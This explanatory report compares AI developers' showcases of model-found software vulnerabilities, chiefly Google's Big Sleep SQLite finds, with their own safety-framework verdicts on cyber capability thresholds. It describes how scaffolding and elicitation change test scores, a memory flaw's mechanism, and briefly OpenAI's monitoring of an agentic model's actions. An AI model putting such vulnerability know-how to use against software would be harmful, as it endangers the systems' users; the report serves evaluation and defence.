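# AI developers' vulnerability discoveries compared with their own cyber safety verdicts

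## What are the two kinds of statement, and why do they seem to conflict?

Companies that build large AI models publish two kinds of statement about what the models can do in computer security. In a showcase, a company announces that its AI found flaws in real software that attackers could have exploited. In a cyber verdict, usually part of a safety report, it states whether a model has reached the level of hacking ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published both.

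Google has made both kinds of statement. In November 2024 Google Project Zero, the company's team of researchers who hunt for unknown flaws, announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Project Zero had built the agent with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and it ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the much newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyber, Google's name for the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's own document, records the same result for the next model in February 2026. These statements seem to conflict because a weaker, older model had already found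 a real flaw in heavily tested software.

The two kinds of statement seem to conflict because the industry regards finding flaws as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, compared its members' policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It found that nearly every company treats the discovery of previously unknown ways into software as a major sign that a model is crossing a threshold.

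The verdicts then began to change. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the more severe of the company's two cyber thresholds. The same year, Google also stopped ruling out that a new model had reached its own threshold.

### Flaws and exploits

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something it should not. Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's size from the file and sets aside that much memory without checking that the size is correct. A picture larger than its stated size can then overwrite memory that the program uses for something else. If the viewer's maintainers do not know about the mistake, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists.

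An exploit is working code or input that uses the mistake to produce an effect the attacker wants. For the photo viewer, that might be a picture that gives the attacker control of the computer when someone opens it. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, because some only crash the program and others sit behind protections that an attacker would have to defeat separately. "The AI wrote an exploit" is therefore a stronger claim than "the AI found a flaw".

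Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which let attackers read memory from web servers, is CVE-2014-0160. A CVE number identifies a flaw without indicating how much harm it could do.

Long before language models, researchers found flaws automatically by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and waiting for it to crash. To fuzz the photo viewer, they would give it millions of slightly damaged pictures. Fuzzing is the natural baseline for a showcase, because an AI adds little if it finds only the flaws a fuzzer would have found.

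### Thresholds and tests

Each verdict is based on a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capability levels and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind published its first *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and was on version 3.1 by April 2026. The cyber threshold is the level at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards against hacking. Google calls its threshold the cyber critical capability level (CCL), and OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical.

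Google DeepMind also set an alert threshold below its CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed that threshold in 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro was still above it, so "CCL not reached" did not mean that Google had seen nothing of concern. When the evidence does not let Google exclude that a model has reached the CCL, it records that it "cannot rule out" the CCL and applies safeguards as though the model had reached it. OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra. This wording means that the developer could not exclude the danger, which is a weaker claim than that the danger is present.

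Most thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers set two groups of novices the same hacking task, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and compare the results. Such trials are slow, so developers rely heavily on automated tests instead.

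The most common of these is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the model must obtain a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. For example, a tester might put a password in a file on a badly configured server, and the model would show that it got in by reporting the password.

A model's score depends a good deal on its scaffold and on elicitation. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Without it, the model can only write text about the code and can't run a program, see it crash and try again. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the model's best performance, for instance by improving the scaffold or rewriting the instructions. If a tester allows one attempt with poor tools, a low score may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

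Capture-the-flag (CTF) results can overstate or understate a model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no standard way of eliciting performance, which makes their scores hard to compare. Weak elicitation lowers scores. The Forum adds that a model may have seen published solutions during training, which would raise its score. Test designers also raise scores by giving the model a clear goal that no real attacker would get.

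### The stages of an attack

Security analysts often divide a cyberattack into stages, which they call a kill chain. Google DeepMind uses seven. Take an attacker who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom:

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker learns what software the hospital runs and who works there.
2. Weaponization. The attacker prepares an exploit and joins it to a harmful program.
3. Delivery. The attacker gets the package to its target, perhaps as an email attachment.
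4. Exploitation. The exploit uses the flaw and gives the attacker a foothold on one machine.
5. Installation. The attacker plants software that will survive a restart.
6. Command and control. The planted software connects to the attacker's own computers and waits for orders.
7. Actions on objectives. The attacker locks the records and demands payment.

Finding a flaw has no stage of its own on this list. Attackers build an exploit for the flaw during weaponization and use it during exploitation. An attacker with a zero-day still has to build the exploit, deliver it, and move from one machine to something worth stealing or breaking. Many attackers instead use a stolen password or a known flaw that the victim has not yet patched.

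The stages matter because Google uses them to assess risk. Its assessors studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every stage had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. This approach follows *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which argued for looking at the whole chain because earlier evaluations had lacked a systematic analysis of attack phases. Under this method, a model that excels at one stage may still save an attacker little overall.

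Finding flaws automatically may also help an attacker a great deal. If an unknown flaw is the scarce and expensive part of an attack, a model that finds such flaws removes the main obstacle. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, the critical bottleneck can fall at any stage, including this one. The kill chain shows that finding flaws is only part of an attack, and how large a part depends on the attack.

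### Who writes them, and for whom

Security researchers wrote at least the early showcases. Sixteen people from Project Zero and DeepMind signed the SQLite announcement, which they addressed to people who defend software. They hoped that AI would let defenders find flaws before software is released, when attackers cannot yet use them. When maintainers receive a report of such a flaw, they must decide whether it is real and fix it if it is. SQLite's maintainers did so the same day.

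More recent showcases also help to sell a product. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's new model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence. In the trade press article *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) reported Google's statement that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google offered the model first to a selected group of defenders. Some readers of such an announcement are possible customers deciding whether to buy or apply for access.

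People who assess risk inside the company reach the verdicts, sometimes with help from outside testers, to inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, deemed Gemini 3 Pro acceptable for deployment after finding that it had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL). The verdicts are also meant for governments and the public, because companies promised them this information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. The following April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying safety document, despite that commitment.

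A verdict can burden the developer that issues it, which a showcase seldom does. When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it tightened security around its more capable models, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new rules.

The division of labour is not strict, because flaw-hunters also write evaluations. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding flaws, and part of the evidence was a test that the Big Sleep team had built. But Google DeepMind used the test to show how good the model was at finding flaws, not to decide whether it had crossed a threshold.

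### The main pairs, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began showcasing their vulnerability discoveries later than Google. OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that looks for flaws in code, in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security the following March. In February 2026, Anthropic publicised flaws that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found. It did the same for Claude Mythos Preview in April, when it opened Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected defenders early access to that model. The safety report corresponding to Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

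The table pairs each showcase with a safety document from the same developer. Some rows span several months because developers do not time the two to coincide. For Google's model cards, the short documents that accompany its models, the table gives the date of the latest update listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

| Developer | Showcase | Date | Safety document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
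| Google | Big Sleep, SQLite flaw | November 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | June 2025 |
| Google | Big Sleep, first list of flaws | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report | November 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash model card | May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon launch | September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | October 2026 |
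| OpenAI | Aardvark | October 2025 | GPT-5 system card | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Codex Security | March 2026 | Notice on Astra | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 flaws | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 system card | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview flaws | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 |

### Three possible readings

Developers may overstate their models' abilities in showcases. They choose what to announce, and they have good reason to report the successes and leave out the failed runs, the false alarms and the hours their own experts put in. The Frontier Model Forum itself concedes that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". But a claim that a model found a flaw in public software is among the easiest AI claims to check, because the maintainers can reproduce the flaw. Google's researchers were also cautious about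 the SQLite find. They called their results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer written for that target would probably do at least as well.

Alternatively, developers may understate the danger in their verdicts. The company that wants to release the model also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the scores. Many thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that developers must use their own judgment to apply them. Weak elicitation, which fails to draw out a model's full abilities, would also bias the verdict in the company's favour. But Google builds a safety margin into its decision and has outside groups test its models, and OpenAI's notice on Astra is hard to explain if the company's only aim was to keep its verdicts low.

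Both statements may also be accurate and answer different questions. A showcase requires a system to succeed at least once on real software, with whatever scaffold and human help its builders gave it. Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro depended on how far the model would cut the average cost of a high-impact attack, and whether severe harm would follow. A single success is weak evidence of how much the average cost would fall. The showcase and the verdict may also cover different systems, since Big Sleep is a model plus a scaffold and a safety report covers a named model.

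This last explanation suits the companies very well, which is a reason to test it. It holds only to the extent that the questions differ. If a developer's own threshold mentions the discovery of unknown flaws, then a showcased discovery bears directly on the verdict, and the developer should explain why it was not enough to meet that threshold. The explanation may hold for some of the three companies and not others, or for the same company in one year and not another, such as 2024 and 2026.

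## What did Google's Big Sleep finds show?

The relevance of Big Sleep's discoveries to Google's cyber safety verdicts depends on how much of the work the model did. Google's researchers described the first discovery, made in 2024, in enough detail to distinguish the model's work from their own, but the company released very little about the most dramatic one, made in 2025.

### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, a scaffold for finding vulnerabilities that Project Zero began building in mid-2023. When Glazunov and Brand (2024) presented Naptime, they were responding to CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which Meta had asked language models to find and exploit memory errors. Meta concluded that the models were a long way from doing this well. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard because each model received a whole source file and had to answer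 with a single input that would crash the program, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything first.

Naptime gave the model tools like those a human researcher uses:

- a code browser, for reading any function and finding where else the program refers to it
- a Python environment, for calculations and for building precise inputs
- a debugger, for running the target program on an input, pausing it and inspecting its state
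- a reporter, for announcing success or giving up

When the agent reported success, a separate controller program checked whether the target had crashed, so a nonexistent flaw would fail the check. The researchers also ran many independent attempts at each problem, because they had found it very inefficient to have a model pursue several ideas within one attempt.

The tools made a large difference. In one group of Meta's tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 out of 1 with Meta's original prompt and 20 attempts, but with Naptime it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 within ten. The 20-attempt score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model later used for the SQLite find, rose from 0.02 to 0.99. Adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability,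 also raised the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to 0.72.

The models had not changed, so the gap shows how much weak elicitation can lower a score. Glazunov and Brand warned that weak elicitation could cause testers to miss a breakthrough in capability.

High scores also had to be interpreted with care. In a second group of tests, some programs contained an accidental shortcut to a crash. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The programs were also small, and each was sure to contain a flaw that the model could reach by typing input. Glazunov and Brand wrote that much of the work in real research is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They thought the tools would have to improve substantially before they mattered to a security researcher's daily work.

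### The SQLite flaw of 2024

About four months later, the system had been renamed Big Sleep and had found a real flaw. Google Project Zero chose SQLite as the target partly because Team Atlanta had found a null-pointer dereference in it earlier in 2024, at a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In this kind of mistake, a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, and it usually crashes. Project Zero wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

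The researchers had the agent search SQLite using variant analysis, which starts from a bug that developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones that remain. Attackers use this method too, and Project Zero had kept seeing exploits for near-copies of patched flaws. Variant analysis suited the language models of the time because it gave them a definite theory to test instead of an open-ended search.

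The team collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to SQLite's code, as starting points and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent a commit's description and the lines it changed, and asked the agent to look for related problems in the current code.

#### What was wrong in the code

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero. Each row also has an identifier called the rowid, which is not an ordinary column, so SQLite gives it the number -1. Any code that handles column numbers has to allow for -1.

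One function in `generate_series`, an extension that produces a table of evenly spaced numbers, mishandled the special value -1. When a query placed a condition on the rowid, the function treated -1 as a real column number, subtracted 1 from it, and used the result, -2, as a position in an array with seven slots.

An array is a row of numbered slots in memory. If a program tries to write to slot -2, it may write to the memory two places before the first slot. In the researchers' tests, that memory held part of a pointer, the address of the data the program would use next, so the program overwrote part of the address and then used it. An attacker who can corrupt an address can sometimes take control of the program, and the team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

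#### How the agent got there

In the run that Project Zero published, the agent started from a large commit that changed how SQLite handles certain search conditions in queries to virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table to the user, but code supplies its contents. The agent guessed that the change had left a mistake in one of two functions that prepare such queries.

The agent first adapted a test that came with the commit. The test failed because it needed a module missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the code for an available virtual table, and chose `generate_series`. It then wrote queries meant to trigger the mistake it suspected.

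SQLite crashed in the code of `generate_series`, not in either of the functions the agent had suspected. The agent had been vague about what it was trying to trigger until it had a crash to examine. It then identified the -1 marker as the cause and wrote a one-line query to request the row with rowid 1 from a series of ten numbers. The flaw was only loosely related to the commit that had started the search.

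The find still counts even though it was accidental, and the researchers remarked that people hunting for one flaw often find another. They also said that it was far from obvious how to trigger the flaw, even when they knew its cause. The agent seemed more familiar with SQLite than they were, and it often used `generate_series` without first looking up which tables existed. It had presumably learned this from public code and documentation, so the same model might do worse on private software.

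#### Who did what

| Stage | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Picked SQLite after Team Atlanta's find | No part |
| Starting points | Collected and filtered commits, wrote the prompt | Read the commit and formed a theory |
| Tools | Built the scaffold and supplied a copy of SQLite | Decided which tool to use at each step |
| Search | No part in the published run | Read code, replaced the failed test, wrote queries |
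| Explanation | Judged the agent's summary accurate | Traced the crash to its cause and wrote the summary |
| Severity | Tested a release version and judged the flaw likely exploitable | No part |
| Disclosure | Reported the flaw to SQLite's developers | No part |

The agent did the middle part of the job, which took real skill. But Project Zero described one successful run without saying how many commits it had tried or how many runs had failed. Readers therefore cannot calculate a success rate or a cost per flaw, the figures that would show how much effort such an agent might save an attacker.

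The agent's result also stopped well short of an attack. The team had given it a debug version of SQLite containing assertions, which are checks that halt the program when something happens that the programmers thought impossible. The agent's query violated a check that the column position was between 0 and 2, and the agent reported the halt and the reason for it. The researchers, rather than the agent, established that the bad write would go ahead in the version ordinary users run, which leaves the check out. Project Zero published no working exploit, and SQLite's developers fixed the mistake before it reached an official release.

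Google claimed a first, but ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported the company's clarification that the claim covered only memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program reads and writes memory. Other AI tools had already found unknown flaws of different types.

#### Would a fuzzer have found it?

The query that triggers the flaw is so short that Project Zero asked why years of fuzzing had missed it, and much of the answer was mundane. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, tested a version of SQLite without `generate_series`. A second fuzzing setup contained a copy of the function from before the mistake. A third covered the right program, but apparently few people used that setup.

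The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a well-known fuzzer. The team included the words `generate_series` and `rowid` in the starting inputs and ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours without success. Adding the necessary keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary did not solve the problem. AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code, but reaching new code was a poor indication that an input was close to triggering this flaw.

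This comparison favours the agent only modestly. A 64-core machine can complete 150 CPU-hours of work in less than two and a half hours. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, as the team admitted, because SQLite immediately rejects most randomly changed queries. A fuzzer designed to write valid queries would avoid this problem, which helps to explain why the team thought a purpose-built one would probably do at least as well as the agent.

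### CVE-2025-6965

Google made a much bigger claim about the second well-known find. In July 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite that only attackers knew about. Walker wrote in *A summer of security* (2025) that Google had predicted that attackers were about to use the flaw and had stopped them. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real attack.

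In this flaw, SQLite again used a negative number as a position in an array. Google published a technical advisory in late August, and Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, forwarded it to a security mailing list. The flaw affected queries that calculate totals, averages and similar summaries. SQLite numbered the columns in such a query but stored the number in a space that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. If a query referred to more distinct columns than that, the number wrapped round to a negative value, and SQLite read and wrote memory outside the array.

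#### What Big Sleep was given

Big Sleep found this flaw with the help of a lead from Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. The group passed what the spokesperson called "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

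Sandra Joyce, who heads that group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to go through two versions of open-source code by hand to find the vulnerability. This suggests that the agent was comparing versions, which is a much narrower task than searching all of SQLite.

Google would not describe the indicators, so it is unclear how much they narrowed the agent's search. They may have pointed to SQLite and to summary queries, leaving a small area to search, or shown only that some widely used program had a flaw, which would make the agent's achievement remarkable. Google also declined to tell The Record who the attackers were, and it refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that it was unclear how Google had concluded that an attack was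 coming. The August advisory explained the mistake in the code but did not answer these questions.

Public records do not show whether Google foiled an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. SecurityWeek found no SQLite flaws on it but cautioned that the list is incomplete. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) listed the flaw's exploitation status as "none" on the day of the announcement. By April 2026, the CISA assessment reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) had changed this to a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the flaw can be triggered, with no sign of active use. These entries would look the same whether Google had stopped an attack in time or no attack had been close.

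#### How serious was it?

Walker called the flaw critical, but Google's own advisory rated it High, one step lower. OpenCVE's entry records a score of 7.2 out of 10 and lists Google as the assigner. *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page from the Spanish security institute INCIBE, lists both that score and a 9.8, rated Critical, from an older version of the same scoring system. The software company Red Hat rated the flaw Important rather than Critical, explaining in its own *CVE-2025-6965* that an attacker would have to write complex queries and get SQLite to run them.

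SQLite's developers take the mildest view of the flaw. In their list of reported flaws, they describe it as a risk only where an attacker can already insert arbitrary database commands into an application. Few applications allow that, and an attacker who can do it can cause a good deal of damage without any flaw in SQLite. The developers generally distrust CVE entries because they think people who earn money or prestige from CVEs exaggerate them. They also have their own reasons to play such reports down. Their one-line description mentions only that SQLite reads past the end of an array, while Google's advisory also describes a write, which is usually more dangerous.

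If Google's account is right, attackers thought this flaw worth preparing to use, which is better evidence of its practical value than any score. But the attackers already knew about the flaw, and Big Sleep helped Google catch up with them, so this is little evidence of how much the agent would have helped an attacker who had no hints. According to Joyce's article, Google had seen attackers use AI to write code, make deepfakes and compose better phishing emails, but had not yet seen an attack in which AI did something that people could not have done.

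### Larger numbers

In August 2025 Google, which had previously published single finds, released a list of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. At the time, Google still judged its models to be below the cyber CCL. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the flaws came from a large-scale run and affected a multimedia framework, an image converter, the Redis database and several other programs. Google rated their possible impact from low to high. It withheld the details until the maintainers had time to fix the flaws, so outsiders could not check the ratings when the list appeared.

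Big Sleep's work had also become more automated. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues in open source* reported that Big Sleep found and reproduced each of the 20 flaws without human help. A human expert reviewed each one before Google sent it to the maintainers. Reproducing a flaw means showing that it can be triggered, which is less than developing an exploit.

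The human review makes the list more reliable, but it also hides the rate of false reports, because Google lists only the 20 flaws that passed. The list would look the same if the expert had rejected 5 other reports, which would make Big Sleep very precise, or 500, which would make it expensive to use because skilled people would have to sort its output.

In November 2025 Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the component that displays web pages in its Safari browser. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could have used them to crash the browser or corrupt its memory, and SC Media added that nobody had observed such an attack. The iPhone update that fixed these flaws fixed 19 WebKit problems in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Patches 19 WebKit Vulnerabilities*, so Big Sleep found about a quarter of them. Apple's credit is stronger evidence than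 Google's own announcements because Apple had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor's product.

Big Sleep also found flaws during 2025 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and there is some evidence of what it missed there. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), which presents a rival tool called AFuzz, reports that Big Sleep found a flaw in one of V8's compilers, the components that translate JavaScript into machine instructions. A flaw with the same underlying cause remained in another of V8's compilers until AFuzz found it. Variant analysis is meant to catch near-copies like this. One miss does not show how often Big Sleep overlooks such flaws, and the researchers had an interest in promoting their own tool. The paper also criticizes Google for not disclosing Big Sleep's architecture, so it is unclear how closely the current system still resembles Naptime.

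The most recent figures come from the Chrome security team in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Big Sleep now runs every 24 hours on new changes to Chrome's code, together with CodeMender. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes CodeMender as an agent that improves code security automatically. In May 2026 the two tools stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users, including one in the most serious class. Google did not give a separate number for Big Sleep.

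According to the same article, Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total counts every security bug they fixed, regardless of who or what found it, so it does not measure Big Sleep's finds. Outside researchers had sent in more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and the Chrome team had built a different AI system early in the year to search the browser's code more efficiently and with fewer false positives. That system, not Big Sleep, found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker who had already compromised part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

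The Chrome team still runs fuzzers alongside the AI tools. It finds fuzzers especially effective at exposing flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

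## What do the cyber thresholds ask, and could finding a flaw meet them?

Finding one flaw would not meet any cyber threshold that Google or OpenAI has published, and Anthropic's main safety policy contains no cyber threshold. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by producing enough working exploits, even if nobody used them in an attack. Google's current threshold also depends on how much harm Google expects to follow, which no demonstration can establish.

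The industry broadly agrees on what a cyber threshold is for. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report describes it as a level of capability at which a model could enable serious harm unless its developer adds safeguards. The Forum also expects developers to weigh how much a model helps defenders, since many hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Its members mostly treat the discovery of unknown flaws as a major warning sign. But a company can watch for that sign without including it in its threshold definition, and Google's definition does not mention it.

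Five questions make the definitions easier to compare: who the attacker is, what the model must do, what it must attack, how independently it must work, and how much harm must follow. If a company doesn't answer one of these, its assessors must answer it themselves when they reach a verdict.

### Google's move towards expected harm

Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026 and rewrote the cyber threshold twice.

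#### Version 1.0, May 2024

Google DeepMind began with two cyber CCLs. A model would reach the first, cyber autonomy level 1, if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers choose the easiest victims, such as a small firm that has not updated its software. Google reasoned that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale.

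The other threshold, cyber enablement level 1, concerned a model capable of "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", for example on critical national infrastructure. Such attacks took expertise and effort at every stage, and Google worried that a model could help an amateur through the difficult steps.

Both definitions describe what a model can do, so Google did not have to estimate whether anyone would use the ability or how much damage would result.

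Finding a flaw is weak evidence that a model has reached either the autonomy or the enablement level. The autonomy level requires a model to carry out the whole attack, and attacks on badly defended firms seldom need a previously unknown flaw. The enablement level concerns amateurs, but professional vulnerability researchers set up Big Sleep's 2024 search of SQLite, so its discovery was no evidence of what an amateur could do with the same model. Google was also still preparing to apply the framework at the time, and aimed to have it in place by early 2025.

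#### Version 2.0, February 2025

The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), redefined both thresholds in terms of cost. A model reached the autonomy level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. Full automation became one example of how it might do so.

Google renamed the enablement level "cyber uplift level 1" and dropped the amateur attacker. The accompanying explanation instead described fairly well-resourced groups attacking critical businesses, national governments and infrastructure. A model reached this level if it gave significant help with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more".

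That tenfold reduction is the only figure in any version of Google's cyber threshold, and it allows a rough calculation. Let *s* be the share of an attack's total cost spent on finding a flaw. If a model makes that step free and changes nothing else, the attack costs 1 − *s* times what it did before. A tenfold reduction therefore requires *s* to be at least 0.9.

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 to find the flaw. Finding the flaw for free would lower the total to $600,000, reducing it by a factor of about 1.7. Under this definition, eliminating that expense would meet the threshold only for attacks in which finding the flaw made up at least nine-tenths of the cost.

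In practice, an attacker who uses one zero-day against a hundred victims spreads its cost across all of them, so getting the flaw for free would save less on each attack. But a model that can find flaws can probably also help write exploits and move through a network, and Google's test included those savings too.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had chosen all its thresholds to be conservative and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would lead to real-world harm.

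#### Version 3.0, September 2025

Google DeepMind then replaced both cyber thresholds with one. A model now reaches the cyber CCL if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition no longer specifies an attacker, a cost reduction or a degree of autonomy.

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack causing $50 billion of damage is 1 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with a particular model. The model adds 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion a year, to the expected harm. Google does not explain whether "severe scale" refers to the $50 billion or to the $1 billion, and it gives no figure for either.

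The new test is stricter than the old one in some cases and looser in others. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack met the 2.0 definition even if hardly anyone wanted to carry out the attack, but it might not be enough under 3.0. A threefold fall would have failed under 2.0 but could be enough under 3.0 if it brought attacks on hospitals within reach of many more criminal groups. The clearest loosening is the removal of the autonomy level. In 2024, a model that fully automated attacks on poorly defended firms would have crossed a threshold. Since September 2025, it crosses one only if Google also expects high-impact attacks and severe harm.

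There is a good argument for the change, since the policy exists to prevent harm and a capability that attackers cannot turn into harm is a poor reason for costly safeguards. But the new test is much harder for outsiders to check. Another laboratory could rerun an experiment on whether a model completes an attack, but not Google's estimate of how many attackers exist, what they want and how well defenders would respond. Google DeepMind itself says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. That analysis matters a great deal because Google deems a model's severe risk acceptable if the model reaches no CCL.

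Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI, so it cannot argue that a model is below the CCL because a rival's model already gives attackers the same help. But when Google decides whether a model that has reached the CCL is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

#### Version 3.1, April 2026

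Version 3.1 keeps the cyber definition word for word, but Google DeepMind now recommends stronger security for a model at that level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It did not go further, because automated defence might offset some of the danger from a stolen model.

The main new feature was a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google applies a proportionate version of its safeguards to models that reach these levels. It created one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyber. It said it might add others.

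Cyber has an alert threshold to warn that a CCL is near, but a tracked level is a threshold in its own right, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI. The commentary praises the new tier for making Google manage risks before they become severe, but criticizes Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

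A model that gives attackers a steady supply of serious flaws might well cause significant harm, such as a series of costly break-ins, without causing severe harm. Google now has a formal level for harm between these two levels for biological weapons, but its published cyber levels go straight from an early warning to severe harm.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels of cyber risk, from Low to Critical, and listed the skills that would move a model out of Low, such as turning a known exploit into an attack. OpenAI deliberately left out vulnerability discovery because, it explained, the harm came less from identifying individual flaws than from building an exploit and using it against a target.

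Finding a flaw counted at the higher levels if the model then built something with it. To reach High in that version, a model had to find and demonstrate high-value exploits against hardened (well-protected) targets, or carry out complete operations from a detailed plan. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was taking over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. OpenAI argued that a model able to find only lesser flaws would not remove a real obstacle for attackers, because they could already buy such flaws cheaply.

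#### High

The current definitions date from April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing that:

- automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets"
- "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities"

The second of these requires both finding flaws and exploiting them, so a model that finds flaws automatically but leaves people to write the exploits has done only half of what OpenAI describes. "Automating" also suggests a repeatable process, so a single success after weeks of expert preparation would be weak evidence.

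OpenAI does not define "operationally relevant". The term most naturally describes a flaw that attackers could use in a real operation, whether or not it is a zero-day. Thousands of organisations are slow to install updates, so a model that automatically found and exploited old flaws in their systems could remove a bottleneck without discovering new ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) explained High differently, as covering models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or meaningfully assist with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. An attacker can use a remote exploit over a network without first having access to the machine.

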